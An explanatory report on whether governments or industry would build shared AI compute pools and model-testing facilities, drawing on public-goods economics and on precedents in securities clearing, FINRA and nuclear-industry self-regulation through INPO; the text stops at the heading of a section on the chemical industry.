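# Shared AI compute and testing facilities: what governments provide and whether industry would build them alone

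## What shared AI infrastructure is and why firms may not build it

Shared AI infrastructure is computing power, testing facilities or tools for artificial intelligence that several organisations use under common rules. Universities, start-ups, government agencies and the big AI companies all have some use for it. Governments have paid for much of what exists, so it is unclear how much companies would have built on their own.

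Shared AI infrastructure comes in three kinds. A compute pool is a stock of processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that outside users can apply to use. The American government's National AI Research Resource is one, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) groups it with the European supercomputing programme EuroHPC. A testing facility brings together the staff, machines and procedures for evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one. A common tool is software, data or a model that others can copy and build on, such as the openly licensed language models that the BigScience research collaboration trained with public grants of supercomputer time.

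University researchers are short of compute. Garrido-Merchán notes that only a handful of firms and states can use the clusters that produce frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. People who test models from outside the companies lack both compute and access to the models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both shortages among the field's open problems. Access here means more than a login, because a tester may need to see a model's internals. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Regulation* that researchers with the right skills may not get to see them.

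AI companies have chips and models, but they have no neutral place to compare their models. A company that wants to know whether its model gives more help with cyberattacks than a rival's can trust the rival's published numbers, hand its own model to the rival, or test whatever version the rival sells to the public, but none of these options is very good.

### Public goods, club goods and free riding

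Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. People can use a public good without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for others. National defence is the standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry. Members share a club good, such as a film in a cinema, and can exclude non-payers. Rice is a private good because a grain that one person eats is gone and the grocer can refuse to hand it over. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource because each catch leaves fewer for others and nobody can easily keep boats away.

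Common tools are the closest to public goods. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and are not used up by sharing, whereas the owner of physical chips can keep people off them. A compute pool is therefore excludable, and it behaves like a club good only while it has spare capacity. Once users have to queue, compute time is a private good, because an hour used by one is unavailable to the others. A testing facility is a mixture, because its operator can refuse to test a company's model, but anyone can read the findings it publishes.

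These labels are not firm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) argues at length that an open licence does not put a model within everyone's reach if the data, compute and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. Even when a dataset can be copied for free, somebody has to host, document and correct it, and that labour is used up. Policy can also change which label applies. If a government gives test results away, nobody has a reason to work out how to charge for them.

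Free riding means benefiting from a shared facility while others pay for it. Public goods encourage free riding because people who pay nothing get the same benefit as those who pay.

### When groups provide for themselves

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interest does not necessarily lead people to act on a common interest, at least in large groups. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. For example, if a tariff would benefit all farmers, each gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the lobby that wins it, and his dues alone are unlikely to decide the vote, so he keeps his money. Olson (2008) gives this example in *collective action*, a dictionary entry restating the theory.

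Group size matters in this theory mainly because it affects whether members notice what the others do. In what Olson calls a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay the full cost alone, so the group will probably get the good. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for each member to notice when another doesn't contribute. It may or may not provide the good, and it needs some coordination to do so. A "latent" group is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. It needs "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual has paid. For example, unions had the closed shop, and American farm organisations took their dues out of the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives.

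In Olson's terms, a handful of leading AI companies would be an intermediate group, or a privileged one if a single company wanted the facility enough to pay for it alone. The general public is a latent group. Olson argues that groups whose members have very unequal stakes, as companies of different sizes might, are more likely to get the shared good, but the biggest member then bears more than its share of the cost and the small ones contribute less than theirs. A group already organised for another purpose has an advantage because it doesn't have to organise from scratch. Even small groups usually provide less of the good than would be best for the group as a whole.

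The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked at groups that had managed. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared Swiss alpine meadows, Philippine irrigation systems, Californian groundwater basins and other resources whose users wrote and enforced their own rules, along with several cases that failed. She concluded that users are more likely to adopt better rules when:

- most of them agree that they will suffer without a change;
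- the change will affect most of them in similar ways;
- they care about the long run;
- information, enforcement and the change itself are cheap;
- they already trust one another and return favours;
- the group is small and stable.

She lists these conditions roughly in order of importance and puts size last, which is where she and Olson disagree. Her cases are common-pool resources, where the main danger is overuse, so the list only partly applies to a facility that nobody has built yet. It is still a useful check on the idea that AI companies will cooperate because there are so few of them. They meet the size condition fairly well, but a company rushing towards its next release has reason to give less weight to the long run, and companies competing for the same customers start with little trust in each other.

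Ostrom later recalled that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name is unfair, since Olson made an exception for small groups. The better criticism is that free-rider models leave out communication, trust and the ability to make binding agreements, as Dietz and Ostrom (2002) note in *The Drama of the Commons*. Companies can sign contracts and, within the limits of antitrust law, talk to each other. This raises the question of what they could achieve if they bargained well.

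### One testing facility, two sets of numbers

Suppose a facility for testing frontier models costs $100 million a year and five firms could use it. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real cases.

In the first version, each firm gains $40 million a year from the facility, perhaps because customers trust a tested model more. The facility costs $100 million, so a firm that built it alone would lose $60 million, and none will. Building it is still worthwhile for the firms as a group, because together they gain $200 million. The table shows what happens as firms drop out, assuming that everyone can use the facility whether or not they pay.

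| Firms paying | Cost to each payer ($m) | Net gain to each payer ($m) | Net gain to each non-payer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | +20 | none left out |
| 4 | 25 | +15 | +40 |
| 3 | 33.3 | +6.7 | +40 |
| 2 | 50 | −10 | +40 if the two built, but they would not |

If all five firms pay, each nets $20 million. A firm that doesn't pay while the other four do nets $40 million, so each would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. Three payers would still come out slightly ahead, but if one of them left, the remaining two would give up and all five firms would get nothing. Three firms might therefore pay while two ride free, or the five might spend years arguing about which three should pay. A rule that the project goes ahead only if all five pay would prevent free riding, but it would give each firm a veto, and Olson expected members to use such vetoes to bargain for bribes.

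Dixit and Olson (1997) analysed such situations in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain and enforce their agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson objected that if bargaining is voluntary, each party must first decide whether to take part. Outcomes in their model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and very small transaction costs were enough to prevent the efficient one. Hong and Lim (2016) tested the game experimentally and found that players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted.

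The obvious remedy is to exclude firms that don't pay. If they cannot have their models tested, staying out is worth nothing and joining is worth $20 million, and the facility becomes a club good. This works only as long as the exclusion is enforced. Once four firms have built the facility, admitting the fifth costs them almost nothing, so they have a strong reason to accept its money. If they split the latecomer's $40 million gain evenly with it, it would pay $20 million, the same as it would have paid as a founder. If it can negotiate a lower fee, it does better by waiting.

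*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) illustrates the damage this can do with two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each family is 8 better off. But if one family refuses to take part and later buys access for half of what the cable is worth to it, the other does best to buy the poor cable. The refuser then gains 10 and the buyer gains 5. Similarly, AI companies risk ending up with a testing facility that is smaller or cheaper than they would jointly want. Founders can guard against this by setting a high late-entry fee in advance, if they can commit to charging it.

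In the second version, each of the five firms gains only $10 million a year, and the public gains $300 million because the tests catch dangerous models before release. The facility is now a better investment for society, with $350 million of benefit for the same $100 million cost. But the firms together gain only $50 million, so they would lose $50 million a year by building it. They would not build it even with perfect trust, no legal fees and an unbreakable lock. The public would not fund it voluntarily either, because 300 million people who each gain a dollar are about as latent as a group can be.

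In the $40 million case, firms can solve the problem by agreeing to share the cost, because together they receive enough of the benefit to cover it. In the $10 million case, most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, so an agreement among firms would not solve it. Economists call effects on people outside a transaction externalities. Adam Smith had the same problem in mind when he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the state has a duty to maintain public works that greatly benefit society but would never repay an individual or a small group.

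Compute for university researchers looks mostly like the $10 million case, because companies capture only part of the value of research that everyone can read. Neutral comparison of rival models could be the $40 million case if customers care about the results. Tests for whether a model would help someone make a weapon seem closer to the $10 million case, because the potential victims have far more at stake than the firm.

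The prospect of a law can change which case applies. Suppose the five firms expect a law that will cost each of them $30 million a year unless they set up the facility themselves. Each firm's gain from the facility rises from $10 million to $40 million, and they could now agree to build a facility that no agreement could have produced before. This still counts as voluntary coordination, meaning joint action that no law requires, but the firms would be acting mainly because they expect a law. If the law comes to seem less likely, they have less reason to pay for the facility.

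### Distrust and secrets

Even when a shared facility makes financial sense, a firm may not want to put its most valuable model on a machine that a competitor runs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses this worry for states, whose partners could leak sensitive information or plant backdoors in infrastructure they build together. Rival firms differ from rival states because courts can punish a firm that breaks a contract. But stolen model weights are hard to recover through a lawsuit, so the worry still applies to firms.

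The other obstacle is that companies lack some of the necessary knowledge, and sharing costs would not give it to them. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive national security information. To judge whether a model's answer would help a bomb-maker, a tester may need to know things that governments keep secret.

### What a government can do

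"Government involvement" covers at least seven different things, and a government can take on several at once.

- Owner: it builds the facility, employs the staff and decides who gets in.
- Funder: it pays some or all of the cost and leaves the running to others. In the $10 million case it would have to put in at least $50 million a year.
- Convener: it brings rivals to the same table and offers them a host that none of them controls.
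- Customer: it buys tests or computing time, which gives a private facility a steady income.
- Supervisor: it lets an industry body write and enforce the rules, and checks that the body does so.
- Source of classified knowledge: it supplies the secrets that some tests need, or runs those tests itself.
- Authority that makes participation compulsory: it passes a law under which firms must join, pay or submit their models.

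If each firm gains $40 million, a law that makes all five pay leaves each one $20 million better off than having no facility, and they might even ask for it. If each firm gains $10 million, the same law leaves each one $10 million a year worse off, and most of the benefit goes to others. Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks the firms owe. If their models create the danger that the tests are meant to catch, making them pay is like making a factory clean up its own pollution. If the facility serves research in general, it seems more natural for taxpayers to fund it.

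Governments can also provide lighter forms of help. The Californian groundwater users whom Ostrom studied negotiated their own limits on pumping, but they relied on technical studies from public agencies and on a court that could enforce a settlement, and they paid part of the cost of both. She doubted that they could have managed if the state had been indifferent. Such help does not guarantee success, since users of the Mojave basin had support from the same state and did not do as well. Ostrom also warned that once officials announce that they will solve a problem, users who have no institutions of their own tend to wait for them to do it.

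### Arguments for and against public provision

Vincent and colleagues argue for what they call public AI: publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Their proposal covers much more than test centres and compute pools, but most of the reasoning applies to those too. Their strongest argument is that a government that builds and runs AI systems regulates better, because it learns things it cannot learn by writing rules for other people's systems. They add that governments have long experience of choosing contractors and coordinating many organisations, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines and the human genome project. Researchers could study a public model closely without depending on a company's goodwill. Common components could become standards, and an industry that relied on them would be less exposed when one private supplier changed its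 policies.

One argument against public provision is that it may be too slow. Chips and models change fast, and a public body that has to specify, tender and approve each purchase may receive hardware that companies are already replacing. The fusion project ITER, whose costs are shared by rival powers, was nine years late, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and private start-ups were on course to overtake it. This is at most weak evidence against public ownership, because the delay may have more to do with ITER's many national partners.

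Political control is another concern. A minister who controls a laboratory's budget can change its mission after an election, or press it to be lenient with a favored domestic company. Ostrom thought that even honest officials tend to impose uniform rules on places that differ, and that the users with the most resources for lobbying usually get rules that suit them. In AI, those users would presumably be the largest companies. A government may also struggle to decide how much to build, because people have an incentive to understate their benefit if they expect to pay in proportion to it.

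Vincent and colleagues acknowledge perhaps the biggest risk for their proposal, that nobody will use public AI unless it is good, or at least competitive with private options. They also warn that offering a service may expose a public body to legal liability, though when they wrote, it was unsettled how liability applies to some uses of generative AI. Falling behind the companies hurts some kinds of facility more than others. A public chatbot competes with private ones for the same users. A compute pool for universities can be well behind what the companies have and still be far better than what a professor could otherwise get. A testing centre can do its job without building the best model, but it needs early access to the companies' newest models and staff who understand them, whom the companies also want to hire.

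## Stock markets: shared clearing and FINRA under a public regulator

The American securities industry built a shared central depository for share certificates largely by itself, and the depository took its present form in 1973. The industry also built a shared database of every order and trade, because its regulator ordered it to in 2012. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is a federal agency founded in 1934. It does much of its work through self-regulatory organisations, bodies that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members. In the 1960s the most powerful of these was the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Today the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices most brokers.

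### The paperwork crisis

In the 1960s, selling a share meant handing over a paper certificate. The seller signed it and sent it to the buyer, who passed it to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank. The agent recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Few certificates covered more than 100 shares, so a buyer of 500 shares usually received five. The historian Wells (2000) reports in *Certificates and Computers* that a trade could take as many as sixty-eight steps, and that a mistake at any step could spoil it.

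Most brokers relied on clerks for this work. A mainframe computer was a fixed expense of up to $1 million in a business that had always gone through booms and busts, whereas firms could lay off clerks in a bust. In 1965 a forecast commissioned by the NYSE put daily trading at ten million shares by 1975, up from five million. Trading reached ten million in 1967 and twelve million in 1968.

Stock certificates stopped arriving on time. Brokers had five days to deliver them, and a trade that missed the deadline was called a "fail". NYSE members had $2.67 billion of fails in April 1968, when the exchange first surveyed the problem systematically, and $4.12 billion in December. From June until the end of the year, the markets closed every Wednesday so that back offices could catch up. Lehman Brothers found that it held $473 million of securities whose owners it couldn't locate, though it sorted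 out nearly all its discrepancies by the end of the year. The Rand Corporation estimated that fails cost NYSE members about $180 million in interest and clerical expenses in 1968.

A well-run firm could not escape by keeping its own books in order. If the broker on the other side of a trade lost the certificate or recorded the trade wrongly, the careful firm had a fail as well. One firm's spending on its back office therefore benefited its competitors, which is a good reason to expect firms to have spent too little. (It wasn't the only reason. Wells quotes a senior partner who explained that the industry's leaders had grown up in the Depression, when a firm survived if it had sales, however bad its back office was.)

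By the end of 1970 nearly a sixth of the country's brokerage firms had gone out of business. Financial History (2025) counts more than 160 that vanished, half of them through mergers. Paperwork was only part of the cause. The NYSE told Congress in 1971 that the worst of the paperwork problems were over by the end of 1969 (statement archived by the SEC Historical Society, 1971). By then trading and share prices were falling, and firms had just signed long leases, hired thousands of clerks and bought computers that often didn't work. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that left it with 4,500 errors in customer accounts. The backlog seems to have weakened many firms before the bear market put them out of business.

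### How netting and a depository work

Netting reduces the number of shares that have to change hands. Suppose three brokers trade Ford shares on the same day. A sells 1,000 to B, B sells 900 to C, and C sells 800 to A. If each trade settles separately, the brokers must deliver 2,700 shares, or 27 certificates of 100 shares each. A clearing company instead adds up each broker's trades at the end of the day:

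| Broker | Shares sold | Shares bought | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | must deliver 200 |
| B | 900 | 1,000 | must receive 100 |
| C | 800 | 900 | must receive 100 |

A gives one certificate to B and one to C, and everyone has what they are owed. Two certificates change hands instead of 27. The brokers net the cash in the same way.

The exchanges already had clearing companies that did this before the crisis. But no such system covered the over-the-counter market, in which dealers across the country traded by telephone, so somebody had to send a certificate for every trade, usually by post. Over-the-counter shares accounted for as much as three-quarters of the fails more than 30 days old. The lack of a clearing company probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because over-the-counter trading had also grown especially fast.

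Netting still leaves some certificates to deliver. A central depository removes most of those deliveries too:

1. Brokers and banks deposit their certificates with the depository, which registers the shares in its own name or that of a nominee. The company's register now shows a single owner for all of them.
2. The depository keeps an account for each member, recording how many shares of each company that member has on deposit.
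3. When A has to deliver 100 Ford shares to B, the depository subtracts 100 from A's account and adds 100 to B's. The certificate stays in the vault, and the transfer agent has nothing to do because the registered owner hasn't changed.
4. B's payment goes the other way. Banks care about this step because many of them could not lawfully pay for securities that they had not yet received.
5. Ford pays its dividend on all these shares to the depository, which divides the money among its members according to their accounts. The members then credit their customers.

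The depository now makes an average of more than 1.3 million such deliveries a day, according to *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, a history published by its parent company, DTCC.

### What the industry built and what Congress added

The NYSE began work on a depository, the Central Certificate Service, in 1964, several years before the crisis. The service opened in February 1969, stopped accepting new deposits a month later because of technical faults, and did not fully resume until August. State law was also an obstacle, because most states required a paper certificate as proof of ownership. Brokers could not legally deliver shares through the depository's books in every state until 1968. According to Wells, the exchange did not resolve all the complications with loans secured by shares until 1970. Private money and skill could not have removed these obstacles without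 help from legislators. By 1971 the service's managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75 percent.

However, the NYSE owned the service, and the banks were reluctant to depend on it. Banks and brokers distrusted each other and blamed each other for the backlog. In 1970 the heads of three large New York banks, two stock exchanges and the dealers' association formed the Banking and Securities Industry Committee to settle the matter. The most detailed insider account is *Former DTC Chairman and CEO William F. Jaenike writes about…*. Jaenike worked on the committee's staff and later ran the depository, so he may be too kind to both, but he acknowledges that the industry did not act out of public spirit alone. Congress was threatening to take over trade processing, and one senator was considering a federal corporation that would replace the private clearing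 companies and depositories. The committee asked for time to solve the problem privately. It also had a working public example in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had already moved government bonds to book entries.

The committee persuaded the NYSE to give up its service for several million dollars, and in May 1973 the service became the Depository Trust Company. Users could buy shares in the company according to how much they had on deposit and how many transactions they made, so that neither banks nor brokers would dominate. Small members could pool their votes to elect directors. The company paid no dividends and refunded any surplus to members. These rules addressed a fear that AI companies also have, of relying on a facility that a competitor controls.

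The firms coordinated voluntarily, but under the threat of a law. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, because they had plenty to gain from the depository anyway. The NYSE started its own version before anyone in Congress was paying attention, so some kind of depository would probably have existed without the threat. The threat seems to have mattered more in getting banks and brokers to share a single depository. Jaenike is unsure whether to credit the fear of federal regulation or the political skill of the committee's director, Herman Bevis.

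Congress dropped only the takeover, although Jaenike writes that it eventually dropped the idea of intervening. In the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, Congress directed the SEC to promote a national system for clearing and settling trades. The law required depositories and clearing companies to register with the SEC, admit qualified brokers and banks, and submit their rules for review. By then the Depository Trust Company had been operating for two years, and its predecessor for four years before that. The law therefore connected and extended existing infrastructure and put it under federal supervision.

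Voluntary adoption also had limits after 1973, even where everyone stood to gain in the end. The depository introduced an electronic system for brokers and institutional investors to confirm their trades. Each side wanted the other to join first, and participation stalled at about half of the potential users. In 1981 the NYSE made the system compulsory for institutions that wanted to keep paying on delivery, and the SEC approved the rule a year later. Jaenike puts the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The industry had nearly the same problem with standard identification numbers for securities. The receiver benefited from having the number on the paperwork, but the sender had no incentive to put it there until the self-regulatory bodies required it.

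### A database built under orders

When the SEC investigates market manipulation, it needs to know who placed which orders, when, and on which exchange. For decades it collected this information by sending brokers paper questionnaires and, later, electronic requests. Exchanges kept their own audit trails, but combining them was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build and run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that records each order from start to finish.

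The exchanges and FINRA took twelve years to build the consolidated audit trail. According to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), they submitted a plan in September 2014 and replaced all of it five months later. The SEC approved the new plan in November 2016. The exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies as the contractor in January 2017 and replaced it with FINRA two years later. They reported full implementation only in July 2024.

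In 2016, the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". That is a little unfair to the people running the system, because it took in 154 trillion events in 2024, roughly ten times the 14.6 trillion records a year that the plan assumed, while the budget was less than five times the estimate. The SEC and the exchanges have since cut some requirements, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

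The most bitter dispute is over who pays. At first the exchanges and FINRA lent money to the company that runs the database. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let them recover the costs through fees. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, complained that brokers would bear more than 80 percent of the cost, according to CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023). Another trade group, the American Securities Association, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan. The court did so partly because the exchanges and FINRA could pass all of their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the system, as National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025) explains. The ruling left the database intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated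 Audit Trail* (2025) notes.

Critics also object to how control of the audit trail is divided. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs it, which critics say gives too much influence to groups that own several exchanges, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. The SEC's April 2026 list of 27 participants supports this criticism. Cboe owns six of them, Nasdaq six and the NYSE five, so three companies hold 17 of the 27 votes.

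In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year interim plan. It divides the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The same two plaintiffs challenged that plan within days. A separate lawsuit disputes whether the SEC had authority to order the database at all.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would still have to report much the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the existing arrangement stays in force until the SEC adopts a final rule. Industry support for federal funding is broad. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade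 Data* (2026) lists SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe among those who asked for it earlier in the year. They have an interest in letting taxpayers pay, but SIFMA had also complained for years about the system's governance.

The depository and the audit trail differ in who benefits. Brokers and banks owned the depository, paid for it and saved money by using it. The exchanges and FINRA make the decisions about the audit trail, but brokers pay much of the cost and regulators use the data. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the depository was close to the $40 million case and the audit trail to the $10 million case. The SEC's order got the database built, but it gave the builders little reason to hurry or to limit costs that others would bear. The comparison is imperfect because the audit trail was also a much larger technical task and trading volume exceeded everyone's forecasts.

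### How FINRA works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC ready to intervene. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. These dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which merged with the NYSE's regulatory arm in 2007 to become FINRA.

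NASD membership was voluntary at first, but firms had a strong reason to join because members could give each other trade discounts and refuse them to outsiders. Olson called this kind of benefit a selective incentive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public. FINRA is currently the only association of its kind, so a firm that dislikes it cannot join a rival.

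FINRA is funded by the industry rather than by taxes. Members pay assessments based on their income and staff, as well as fees on trades. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms.

FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects their books, investigates complaints, and can fine, suspend or expel a firm. An expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The SEC supervises all of this work, reviews FINRA's rules, can change them or impose its own, and hears appeals against penalties. A firm that loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

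This arrangement appeals to the government because it gets detailed supervision without paying for it. Around 1970 the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and the NASD together had three times as many employees as the SEC and four times as much money, according to Wells. They also knew the securities business. In 1968 the SEC concluded that the NYSE was too soft on firms with large backlogs, but it lacked the staff to take over the job, so it pressed the exchange to act.

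### Drift towards the government and towards the members

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), a response to proposals for a similar body for AI, argues that self-regulators gradually turn into arms of the government, remaining private while federal officials decide more and more of what they do. In 1975, for example, the same amendments that covered clearing gave the SEC more power to review the self-regulators' rules and penalties and to write rules of its own.

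Frazier thinks that the Constitution pushes in the same direction. Congress generally can't give a private organisation coercive power and leave it unsupervised, so the more power such a body has over unwilling firms, the more closely a public agency must supervise it. But close supervision brings back the delays and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In 2024, at a preliminary stage of a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling is good evidence for Frazier's dilemma but weaker evidence that the drift is harmful, and Frazier accepts that some of the drift was justified.

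The opposite worry is that a self-regulator will come to serve its members, and a majority of public governors does not fully remove that worry. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. They also compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers they rated.

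The NYSE's behaviour in the crisis is a more concrete example. Its members had to hold a minimum amount of capital, and by early 1970 many were close to the limit or below it. The exchange interpreted the rule generously. Its president, Robert Haack, later said that enforcing it literally would probably have put half of Wall Street out of business. The SEC urged the exchange to be stricter in April 1970, but the exchange prevailed, partly because the SEC depended on it to enforce the rule. Leniency may well have been right, because the exchange had only $25 million to protect the customers of failed firms, and closing a firm with chaotic records took months. The exchange was also strict at times, and by June 1968 it had restricted the business of 47 firms with bad backlogs. But an association of brokers was deciding which brokers should survive, and an outsider could hardly tell whether it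 was being prudent or favouring certain firms.

The NASD came to favour its members' interests, which led to more federal control. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police the dealers on Nasdaq, the market it owned, and that those dealers had gained too much influence over the NASD. As part of its settlement with the SEC, the NASD had to build an audit trail of orders and trades on Nasdaq. FINRA used that system until 2021, when the Consolidated Audit Trail was reliable enough to replace it.

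## Nuclear, chemicals and offshore oil: shared bodies formed after accidents

The brokers' self-regulators, including FINRA's predecessor, worked under the SEC from the 1930s. In nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil, companies set up their main shared safety bodies after an accident at one company hurt the whole industry. The nuclear body inspects its members' plants, the chemical programme gives its members codes of practice, and the oil body keeps emergency equipment ready. Much of the difference in their results seems to depend on what happens to a company that doesn't do its share.

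### Nuclear power: INPO

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there had closed it in time, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

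The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*. A utility with a perfect record suffered along with the plant's owner. The commission, the federal inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, looked at other dangerous industries for lessons.

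President Carter's inquiry into the accident, the Kemeny Commission, made recommendations on training, emergency planning and the regulator, among other things. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the scholar Joseph Rees found four themes in them: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. Before the end of 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to work on all four. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

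INPO's main work is inspecting plants. Around 2011, its inspectors visited each of 66 sites every 24 months, and each inspection lasted five to six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Twenty-six utilities operated the 104 reactors at these sites. The inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. They watch people work and check equipment and paperwork, and INPO then grades the plant.

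INPO also runs the information exchange that the industry lacked before Three Mile Island. Plants report their failures and near misses to INPO, whose analysts pick out the ones that could happen elsewhere and send every operator a warning with recommendations. At the next inspection, the team checks whether the plant has acted on the recommendations.

The utilities fund INPO through membership dues. When they founded it, they were regulated monopolies that could generally pass such costs on to their customers, so paying dues did not put a utility at a competitive disadvantage.

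The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can embarrass the people who run a plant, though it cannot close the plant. It keeps plants' grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings. An executive whose plant has a bad grade has to face colleagues whose own reactors might have to shut down if his has an accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, calls this an example of "communitarian regulation".

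Insurance adds some financial pressure. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if the damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the responsible owner's liability insurance, so the owners have a direct stake in each other's competence.

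The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can impose the strongest sanctions, because it can fine reactor owners or shut reactors down. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the agency the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Rees.

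INPO sometimes needed the regulator to act before a plant's owner would respond. Its inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the reactors were idle and losing money.

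### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent in the 2000s. A typical reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year around 1980, but these later became rare. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, but operators have fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake when a reactor seldom shuts down unexpectedly. Rees credits much of the improvement to self-regulation.

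It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes increased regulation and stricter enforcement to the accident, and whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against new plants. Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve, because an idle reactor costs a lot and earns nothing. Operators would presumably have learned something from twenty more years of practice too.

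Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC could also miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier stuck valve, found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both organizations inspected the plant.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because it did things that the NRC could not easily do. A plant manager is likely to be more candid with a visiting engineer from another utility than with an official who can fine him, and a regulator can't make chief executives ashamed in front of their peers. But INPO has always operated alongside the NRC, so the record does not show whether it would have worked alone.

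### Chemicals: Responsible Care

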